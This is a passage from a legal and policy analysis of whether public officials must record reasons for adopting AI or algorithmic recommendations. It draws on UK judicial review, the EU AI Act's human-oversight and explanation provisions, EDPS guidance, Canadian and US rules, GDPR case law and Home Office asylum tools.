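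A defence lawyer in Kentucky could recalculate the bail risk score, but the number doesn't show why that level of risk justified jailing or releasing the defendant. Scores from machine learning are harder still to use as reasons. Williams explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that a machine-learning system builds its own model from data and is far less transparent than a set of written rules. Sales (2025), who was a judge in Oakley and is now on the Supreme Court, warns in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that even experienced engineers may be unable to understand or evaluate such a system.

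English courts have already been unwilling to let public bodies rely on figures without showing how they reached them. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe three examples:

- In Savva (2010), the Court of Appeal required a London council to publish and explain its formula for calculating personal care budgets, as part of the duty to give reasons.
- In Ames (2018), the High Court held that the Legal Aid Agency could not keep secret the calculator behind its offer of lawyers' fees in a criminal case.
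- In Eisai (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the body assessing whether medicines are cost-effective had treated a drug company unfairly by refusing it a fully working copy of its model.

These cases concern access to the tool. They make it hard for a public body to argue that the tool's result is a reason in itself, but they do not require officials to explain why they accepted a result.

A rule-based flag can give a complete reason for a decision when the rule checks exactly the conditions that the law sets. If a benefit is only for parents of children under 18, "the child is 19" is enough to justify a refusal, and Danish law accepts such short statements. A flag is not a complete reason when the official has to weigh different factors, as with the self-harm marker. And if the flag came from one of IPIC's many secret rules, the woman's lawyer could not read the reasons that the caseworker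 took from it.

A language model could write text that looks just like a planning officer's report, including a paragraph on the marker and the medical evidence. On paper, it might well pass the legal test. But when a court infers, as in Fabre, that councillors shared their officer's reasons, it assumes that the officer held those views and that the councillors knew them. A language model's text may not describe how the system reached its recommendation, and no person presents it as their own opinion. If the official accepts the text without reading it, the file contains reasons that nobody held.

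### Are the existing duties enough?

Some administrative lawyers think that decisions made with AI need no new duty to give reasons, because the existing one covers them. In their view, reasons are the legal justification of a decision, not an account of what caused it. Caseworkers don't have to describe the activity of their neurons, they argue, so the mathematics of an algorithm shouldn't be required either. For example, if a Danish authority refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child because the illness is not serious enough, she needs to know which facts and legal criteria led to the refusal. The authority owes her this whether a person, a computer or both prepared the decision, and it remains fully responsible for the result.

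They also suggest a practical check. A caseworker and an AI system would each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior civil servant would choose the more convincing draft and finalise it without knowing which of them had written it. The final decision would then go into the system's training data.

They are right that an official can justify a decision without understanding the software, and a symmetric duty would not require him to. But their argument assumes that the person affected eventually receives a reasoned decision. That assumption is safe for a Danish benefits claim, but less safe in England, where public bodies have no general common-law duty to give reasons, and less safe still for an internal step such as accepting an IPIC recommendation. The proposed check may also fail, because a civil servant who compares two drafts may choose the better-written one, and he will not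 know whether it left something out unless he opens the file.

### Fettering and delegation

British rules on discretion already restrict officials from adopting advice unthinkingly. When an Act gives officials discretion, they must consider each case on its merits. They may follow a general policy, but they unlawfully "fetter" their discretion if they refuse to listen to anyone who asks for an exception. They also act unlawfully if they let someone without the legal power make the decision for them. They may take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result.

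The standard example is Lavender (1970). The Minister of Housing refused a company permission to dig for sand and gravel on good farmland. In his decision letter, he explained that his policy was to refuse such applications if the Minister of Agriculture objected, and that the Minister of Agriculture had objected to this one. The court quashed the refusal because the Minister of Housing had in effect let another minister decide. The company could prove this only because he had written down his reasons for following the other minister's view.

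Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, apply these rules to officials who work with automated systems. They argue that an official who follows a system's prompts without reflection could be fettering his discretion. An official who considers the prompt but overlooks other important facts may have failed to take account of relevant considerations, and one who never looks into the facts may have breached his duty to make reasonable inquiries. Their argument is cautious because no court had applied these principles to automation bias when they wrote.

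The greater problem is evidence. If the caseworker never considered the woman's marker, her lawyer can argue that he ignored a relevant fact without having to prove why he ignored it. Proving that a whole office defers to a tool is much harder, because officials rarely admit it. Kazim and Tomlinson expect such deference to show up mainly in data on how often officials depart from the system's prompts, which the government may not collect or publish. Even good data would be open to the same doubt as IPIC's acceptance rate.

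Sales thinks that a public body could lawfully use such a system if the human decision-maker can show that his oversight was meaningful, that he had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that he considered all the relevant data. A record with only a date and the word "accepted" shows none of these. Officials also cannot safely wait until somebody sues to explain a decision, because courts distrust reasons produced after the event, particularly new ones. Sales would be somewhat more willing to accept late reasons for automated decisions, because the system often cannot give them at the time. But he thinks courts should examine them carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result himself.

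So a public body that does not record its reasons for following recommendations is taking a legal risk. The risk may be small in practice, because most people affected never go to court and many do not know that a tool was involved. The rules also apply only where an official is exercising a legal power, and the Home Office could argue that choosing a case from IPIC's list is not an exercise of one.

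### Ministers and their advisers

The duty to put a disagreement in writing is stricter at the top of the British government. Each department's senior civil servant, usually the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer must ask the minister for a written direction. No direction is needed if the minister accepts the officer's advice. Once directed, the officer carries out the instruction, the minister takes responsibility for it, and the papers go to the government's auditor.

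In April 2022, for example, the Home Office's permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that he could not show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be good value for money, because the evidence that it would deter others from coming was too uncertain. She directed him to go ahead, arguing that the lack of precise forecasts should not delay the policy.

These letters are mainly meant to protect the adviser, who would otherwise have to defend spending that he had opposed. This justifies asking for a letter only when the minister disagrees with him. It is a poor justification for IPIC's one-sided rule, since the tool does not have to answer to anyone if the caseworker rejects its recommendation.

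The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war examined what can happen when ministers accept advice too easily. Its 2016 report found that British policy had rested on flawed intelligence and assessments that should have been challenged but were not. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed the intelligence for ministers, had never examined whether Iraq might no longer have chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

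Unlike an IPIC recommendation, these assessments came with written reasons, and a minister who followed them could have adopted those reasons as easily as a planning committee does. If he had been required to explain why he accepted the assessments, he might have asked how the committee that wrote them knew what it claimed. Or he might have written only that the committee was confident.

The inquiry also criticised a decision for which it could find no clear basis. On 14 March 2003, days before the invasion, the Attorney General asked Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches of a UN resolution, because the legal case for war depended on this. Blair confirmed it the next day. Thirteen years later, with access to the government's papers, the inquiry could not tell exactly how he had reached that conclusion.

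## Do human-oversight rules such as the EU AI Act require reasons for following the AI?

Human-oversight rules usually ensure that officials can reject a system's output, but leave open how they should account for accepting it. The most detailed of these rules, the European Union's AI Act, does not require written reasons for adopting or overriding a recommendation. An agency subject to the Act could copy IPIC's one-sided menu without breaking any explicit rule.

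### Which systems, and from when

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. One group of these, listed in Annex III, includes AI for migration, policing, education and access to public benefits. The other group is AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as lifts. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A public authority that uses a system counts as a deployer, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act doesn't cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

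The high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Parliament (2026) had adopted the text in June. Lawmakers split it from a wider package so that the delay would take effect in time (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). These dates cover both the design rules in Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26.

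Systems already on the market may have longer to comply. The 2024 text mostly exempted them unless their design changed significantly, but it required providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus kept a grace period and clarified who benefits from it.

The Act doesn't bind the Home Office, because the UK has left the EU. An EU ministry using the same tool might not be covered either. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people, which is what IPIC appears to be. A machine-learning version could still fall outside the high-risk duties if its provider judged, before launch, that it did only preparatory work, such as choosing which file to open next. This exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, so it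 would depend on the disputed question of whether IPIC does so. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the exemptions for ignoring the risk that officials will rely too heavily on a tool meant only to support them.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 gives the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither paragraph mentions recording anyone's reasons.

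Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The second option could create a duty to give reasons for following the AI as well as for overriding it. If a provider's instructions required officials to write a reason whenever they adopted an output affecting someone's liberty, the deployer would probably have to make them do it, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. But no clause obliges a provider to include such an instruction, and a company that sells a recommendation tool has little incentive to make its recommendations harder to accept.

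Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- (e) stop the system safely.

All five are abilities, and an official who has them but never uses them may leave the same log as one who uses them in every case.

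Point (d) gives the official the power to override the AI without requiring any paperwork, so an agency that required reasons only for overrides would be adding that duty itself. A lawyer might argue that a menu like IPIC's weakens this power by making it slower to override the AI than to follow it, when paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. But having to choose one reason from a list takes little effort, and the argument would be easier to make about an agency that demanded a page of justification for each override.

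Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This makes adoption harder than rejection, the reverse of IPIC, because one official's agreement isn't enough. But neither person has to explain what convinced them, so both could confirm a match after only a glance at the photographs. EU or national law can also drop the requirement, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which a public authority is most likely to want such a system.

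### What the records contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers automatic logs (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 26 sets out deployers' duties, including what they must do with these logs (European Commission, *Article 26*).

| Provision | What it requires | Would it show why an official adopted an output? |
|---|---|---|
| 12(1) and (2) | Logs of events that help people trace risks and monitor the system | Only if the designers chose to log reasons |
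| 12(3), remote biometric identification | Time of each use, database searched, input that produced the match, names of those who verified it | No, only who agreed |
| 26(2) | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | No |
| 26(5) | Monitoring, and reports of risks and serious incidents | No |
| 26(6) | Keeping the logs for at least six months | No, it only preserves what is there |
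| 26(10), biometric searches of recorded material | An entry in the police file for each use, and annual reports | Perhaps indirectly |
| 26(11) | Telling people that a system helps to make decisions about them | No |

Police who run face recognition on recorded footage come closest to having to give reasons for following the AI. To search for a suspect, they generally need authorisation, before the search or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They therefore have to explain why they used the system. They also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone, so an officer who arrests a man after a match needs some further ground, which a good case file will record.

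Monitoring under Article 26(5) has the same blind spot as IPIC's rejection menu, because the deployer can report to the provider and the regulator only the problems that somebody has noticed. Six months is also a short time to keep a log if the person affected finds out later that a system was involved. (Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation, which is separate from any record the official makes for himself.)

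Article 26(3) of the EU AI Act leaves deployers free to decide how they organise human oversight. An agency could therefore require officials to give reasons both for following and for overriding AI recommendations, or only for overriding them.

### Why the Act names automation bias

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act, which mentions automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. The Act mentions no others. They found little in the drafting history to explain why automation bias was included. The Commission mentioned it in its first draft in April 2021. The European Parliament warned in an opinion that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments, but the final recitals do not repeat the warning.

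Their own explanation is that lawmakers chose which mistakes to tolerate. People also sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human adviser even when it is more accurate, and the Act has no clause about that. On this reading, lawmakers considered it less serious to override the AI wrongly than to follow it wrongly. Requiring reasons only for overrides pushes officials towards following the AI, so an agency that did this would comply with the wording of Article 14 but work against its purpose. That is a lot to infer from a single clause, and the drafters may have borrowed a familiar term from aviation research.

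Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Psychologists trace the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment as well as to the interface. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls only the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias, but they argue that deployers share the duty because the "necessary" training and support they must give overseers should be whatever Article 14 makes necessary. They also expect some providers to treat a printed warning as enough. They reject that reading because the Act requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective.

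Enforcing the duty will be hard. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias, so a claimant would usually need evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think the practical route is for experts to review the conditions in which officials worked and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. In a hypothetical case, forty AI recommendations adopted eight seconds apart would be strong evidence, but intervals of four minutes would prove little, since the caseworker might have been reading the files or answering emails.

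The expert also has to know which AI recommendations were wrongly adopted, and often there is no agreed answer. One of their examples is a system that shortlists job applicants, whose provider promises that women will be selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three out of ten women and four out of ten men, so the rate for women is only 75% of the rate for men. A manager who accepts the shortlist seems to have ignored a warning sign, but he may have decided that the gap was fair because the numbers were so small that picking one more woman would have closed it. Unless he gives his reasons, nobody can tell whether he made that judgement or never looked at the gap.

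Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. They don't propose written reasons as the remedy. The standards matter because a provider that follows one can generally presume that it complies with the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them, and the delay in producing them was a main reason for the Omnibus. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own guideline on Article 14.

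How inspectors test for compliance will matter as much as the wording of the rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the screen has a box for reasons, but an experiment would be needed to find out whether officials who fill in the box catch more errors.

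### What the European Data Protection Supervisor tells reviewers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published the technical paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper is not a legal interpretation. It covers rule-based systems as well as AI, so its advice would fit a tool like IPIC. It examines a dozen common assumptions about oversight and rejects them all.

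The EDPS questions the assumption that reviewers with the authority to override will feel able to use it. It says they may hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly if the recommendation later proves correct, which amounts to defensive deference. In Poland, for example, employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

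Another assumption is that the reviewer's aims match the purpose of the review. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to people on welfare. Many issued the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Staff would have been under the same pressure if they had also been required to write reasons.

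The EDPS also says that a human signature alone does not stop a decision from being automated. If an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one. It advises deployers to presume this wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. It is also wary of explanations from the system, because a neat explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

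The paper's advice about reasons is surprisingly one-sided. In a passage on training, the EDPS notes that operators might have to give feedback or an explanation if they reject an output, but it doesn't mention either for accepting one. An agency that turned this passage into a procedure would end up with something like IPIC's menu, although the same paper identifies fear of overriding as a problem.

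The alternative it mentions next is more useful. Where time allows, the official records his own decision before he sees the system's. A later reader could then tell whether he agreed with the system or gave way to it, even if he recorded no reasons. For the woman with the self-harm marker, the caseworker would put down "stop" or "proceed" before seeing the recommendation. IPIC couldn't easily work like this, because its recommendation is what puts her name on his screen. The method would suit a system that advises on applications people have already made.

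The EDPS says that a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer can reflect on it but may also be swayed by it, whereas two people who don't know each other's answers decide independently. Article 14 requires separate verification of biometric matches but does not expressly bar the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

To check on reviewers, the EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much staff depend on the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is as hard to interpret as IPIC's acceptance rate. Airport security uses a more direct test, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons among the real X-rays and records whether the screener spots them. An agency could similarly plant wrong recommendations and count how many its officials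 adopt, as long as it caught them before they affected anyone.

### Canada and the United States

Canada comes closer than the EU to requiring reasons for following an AI recommendation, though only indirectly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers both systems that assist officials and systems that decide alone. A department must complete a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

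Amendments in 2023 specified what the department must tell someone when such a decision denies them a benefit or service. Above the lowest level, the explanation has to cover the system's role, its output, and a justification of the decision with the main factors behind it. The duty depends on what happens to the person, not on whether the official agreed with the system. When an official follows the system's recommendation, the department has to justify a refusal but not an approval. Explanations therefore go to people who are likely to want them. The rule also removes the odd incentive in IPIC, because refusing a claim takes the same effort whatever the system recommended.

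The directive falls short of a symmetric duty to give reasons. It leaves wrong approvals unexplained, which matters to whoever pays for them. It also doesn't require officials to state what they checked or why they found the output convincing, so their justification can consist entirely of factors that the system supplied. The questionnaire is one-sided too. It asks whether the system keeps a trail of its recommendations and whether the department logs when officials override them. A reviewer could use those records to work out which recommendations officials adopted, but not why.

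In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Officials who use the systems don't have to record reasons for adopting or overriding their output, but an agency's chief AI officer must give written reasons for waiving a safeguard. Requiring reasons only for departures is easier to defend for these safeguards than for bare AI recommendations, because the safeguards come from a published policy with its own justification.

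### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan questioned the whole approach before the AI Act was final. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as does Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Others stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, or require "meaningful" human involvement, a term used in Washington State's face recognition law.

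Green finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking that these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies create a "false sense of security" because they allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as a human oversees it. Agencies and vendors can then adopt a faulty tool and leave a junior official to answer for its mistakes. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the machine takes the blame and so protects the machine and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver.

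A duty to give reasons for following as well as for overriding recommendations is open to the same criticism. If the caseworker cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one, making him sign a paragraph in its favour strengthens the Home Office's defence and weakens his, without making the woman with the marker any safer. The duty might still help expose the failure. If the same sentence turned up on 400 files, the agency and its critics would have evidence that the oversight was not working, which a column of dates doesn't give them.

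Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the task and respects fundamental rights, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. Without that evidence, it could not use the tool for those decisions. Second, the agency would have to publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the tool.

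Under this scheme, the Home Office would have had to show, before expanding IPIC, that caseworkers notice bad recommendations. The department would have to give the main reasons, and these would cover the rules and filters that a caseworker's reasons cannot.

Green's 2022 review is partly out of date because it covers the Commission's 2021 proposal instead of the final Act. It is also incomplete, since he found his documents through searches and news stories. Governments have since adopted parts of what he wanted. Canada publishes its impact assessments, American agencies have to write theirs, and the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. That assessment must describe the oversight measures but need not prove that they work, and none of the three requires public approval.

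### What defenders of oversight reply

Defenders accept much of Green's evidence but blame how agencies set up oversight. The EDPS relies on a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight can be effective if the reviewer has the means to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's advisers lacked at least the freedom, and Robodebt's staff worked for managers with other aims. On this view, their failures are weak evidence against oversight in a well-run office. That may be right, but someone would then have to check that an office is well run before relying on its oversight, which is close to what Green demands.

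Others point out that human reviewers have purposes besides catching errors. In 2023, three American law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, listed several, including making a decision legitimate by supplying its reasoning, and treating the person concerned with dignity. Green accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. A caseworker may predict missed appointments less accurately than software but still be the only one who can weigh an unusual medical report. This defence of human review fits a duty to give reasons fairly well. It applies less well to an official who clicks "accept", since he supplies no reasoning and never meets the person concerned.

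Approving a system in advance cannot deal with a single unusual case, so the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants human reviewers as well as institutional review, including public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use. It also describes an earlier proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers will sometimes be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in oversight decisions, and publish tests of how well the oversight performs. People affected by a system could go to court. Laux concedes that none of this would make AI systems free of risk.

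Public approval is no guarantee either, since an elected legislature had approved the recommendations that swayed Kentucky's bail judges.

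## Can the person affected make an official defend a decision that followed the AI?

Someone disadvantaged by a decision can often make the public body defend it, but can rarely make the official explain why she followed the AI. The rights that help them support contestability, which is the ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge it and have it reconsidered. They need to find out that an AI system was involved, get an explanation, put their case, have a human reconsider the decision and, if all that fails, go to court.

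British asylum claims are a useful example of these steps. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion dated 22 February 2026 that three barristers wrote for the campaign group Open Rights Group, examines two generative AI tools at the Home Office. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions using the department's notes on country conditions. The barristers were advising a client worried about the tools, and they had only the limited information that the Home Office has made public.

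Neither tool proposes a decision, so neither strictly makes a recommendation. But a caseworker who relies on a summary accepts the system's selection of important facts, and she may leave as little evidence of checking it as someone who clicks "accept" in IPIC.

Suppose a man claims asylum because he belonged to an opposition party. Halfway through a long interview, he mentions that police visited his mother's house after he left. The AI summary omits the visit. (The barristers cite research showing that language models can neglect the middle of a long text.) The caseworker refuses his claim and writes that the authorities have shown no interest in him since he left.

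### Finding out about the tool

The man would not know that a tool had summarised his interview. The Home Office said in reply to a freedom-of-information request that it had not told interviewees about the tool during the pilot and would not tell them after the rollout, because the tool is only an aid and the caseworker still has to review the full transcript.

The barristers think this silence is probably unlawful. In their view, common-law fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to see the summary. Their best argument is that the applicant is best placed to correct a summary of his own words. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate, although the department hasn't explained what it counted as an inaccuracy. At that rate, putting all 62,171 cases awaiting a first decision in September 2025 through the tool would produce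 about 5,600 inaccurate summaries.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require that people be told when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The GDPR already requires notice of automated decisions, but not of decisions in which a human plays a real part.

### Getting an explanation

People often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, as Austria's social ministry tells businesses (Sozialministerium, 2025). The right most relevant to a decision that followed an AI recommendation is in *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental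 rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 can still apply when a human makes the decision, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI output, not only fully automated ones. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

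It is not entirely clear when Article 86 began to apply. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. Before the Omnibus, the Sozialministerium gave consumers the same date for Article 86. The amending text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August 2026.

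An authority that doesn't want to explain a decision could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. It could also rely on the grace period for older systems, which for public authorities ends only in August 2030. On that reading, a man whose benefit claim an old system helped to refuse might wait until 2030 for an explanation. His lawyer would answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. Both readings are arguable. If the lawyer is right, the man has a right to an explanation before anyone has to tell him that an AI system was used.

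Suppose a benefits office answers his request properly, writing that the system proposed refusal, that a caseworker reviewed the file and agreed, and that his bank records showed more income than he had declared. This covers the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. It doesn't tell him why the caseworker found the proposal convincing, or whether she considered his letter explaining that the money was a loan. If she recorded nothing, the office can only admit that it doesn't know or ask her to reconstruct her thinking months later. The missing adoption reason first hurts him here, because he has to challenge a judgement without knowing what it was.

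The GDPR gives a more developed right to an explanation, but it covers the machine's part in a decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in Dun and Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to the data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

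The benefits claimant could use such an explanation to show that the system had treated his loan as income. He still wouldn't learn whether the caseworker had noticed the mistake and refused him for some other reason.

According to an opinion piece on the website of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right. That seems correct for fully automated decisions, but when an official adopted a recommendation, Article 86 may be the only one of the two that applies.

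### Being heard and getting a second look

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as would be usual for a public body, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

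The word "solely" makes the rule easy for agencies to avoid, because they can put an official between the system and the decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in SCHUFA, case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the data, arguing that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked.

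It isn't certain that this covers a public office using its own tool. The ruling concerned contracts, and the gap that worried the court arose because two organisations were involved. If it does, the more convincing an official's written reason for following the AI, the weaker the affected person's claim to the rights in Article 22 could be. An official who records that she checked the medical report and reached her own view gives the agency good evidence that she did not draw strongly on the recommendation. That is fair if she did think for herself, but if the sentence was boilerplate, the person loses those rights and gets nothing in return.

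The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The new articles permit most automated decisions if the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

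The test is the right one for a caseworker who clicks "accept" on a recommendation. The Home Office also has a general duty to show that it complies with data-protection law, so an empty record could count against the department if the person affected gets as far as a regulator or a court.

The test does not help the man whose summary left out the police visit. His caseworker weighed his credibility, considered conditions in his country and wrote the refusal, so her involvement was surely meaningful, even though she never learned of one of his best facts. The barristers take a similar view of the common law because, as they understand the tools' use, caseworkers neither hand over their decisions nor fetter their discretion.

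They look instead to the ordinary data-protection rights to see personal data and correct mistakes in it. An immigration exemption can remove many of these rights, but only where using them would probably prejudice immigration control, and they don't see how checking a summary could do that. If the man had received the summary before the decision, one email from his lawyer could have put the police visit back in front of the caseworker, who would then have had to deal with it.

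### Going to court

An asylum applicant receives his refusal in writing and can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The judge decides the claim afresh on the evidence, so the applicant can describe the police visit himself and point to it in the transcript. The judge doesn't need to know how the caseworker used the summary. When a full appeal like this is available, a caseworker's failure to give a reason for following the AI is more likely to cause the applicant delay and anxiety than to lose him the case.

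It matters far more if he cannot appeal. When the Home Office certifies a claim as clearly unfounded, the applicant's remedy is judicial review, in which the court examines how the department decided. He would argue there that the caseworker ignored a relevant fact. In asylum cases, courts expect officials "to show by their reasoning" that they properly considered every factor that might favour the applicant. On paper, this requirement already achieves much of what a symmetric duty would.

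But a letter based on a faulty summary can look complete, because it deals with every point in the summary. The man can find the gap only by comparing the letter with his transcript, which the Home Office makes available to him or his lawyer along with the recording. He can't check the caseworker's use of Asylum Policy Search in the same way, because he sees neither the question she typed nor the answer she got.

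The Home Office says that the tools do not replace any part of the decision. The barristers reply that summaries would save little time if caseworkers still read everything, and the department's evaluation found that the tools saved 23 minutes a case. This may mean that caseworkers no longer read everything, though a summary might also help them read a transcript faster. The evaluation also concluded that the tools had not affected the quality of decisions, apparently because caseworkers with and without them reached similar proportions of each outcome. This is a weak test, because two groups could each refuse 40 applicants in 100 but refuse different people.

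A caseworker's note explaining why she accepted the summary would have helped in judicial review only if it was specific. The court would have learned nothing from "I have considered the summary and the transcript", but the man's lawyer could have disproved "The summary matches the transcript on his arrest and on events after he left". The barristers instead want the tool to link each statement to its source, the system to make caseworkers view the source material, and an audit trail to record that they did.

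### Who challenges, and what

People contest decisions that go against them, so an appeal may expose an official who wrongly refused an application, whether by following the AI's recommendation or by overriding it. Nobody appeals when an official wrongly approves an application, whether by following the AI or by overriding it. If a benefits tool wrongly approved 1,000 claims and wrongly refused ten, the appeals would make the tool look too harsh. Planning is a partial exception, because objectors can sue over a permission, as they did in Oakley and Dover. Most systems that recommend benefits or bail have no such objectors.

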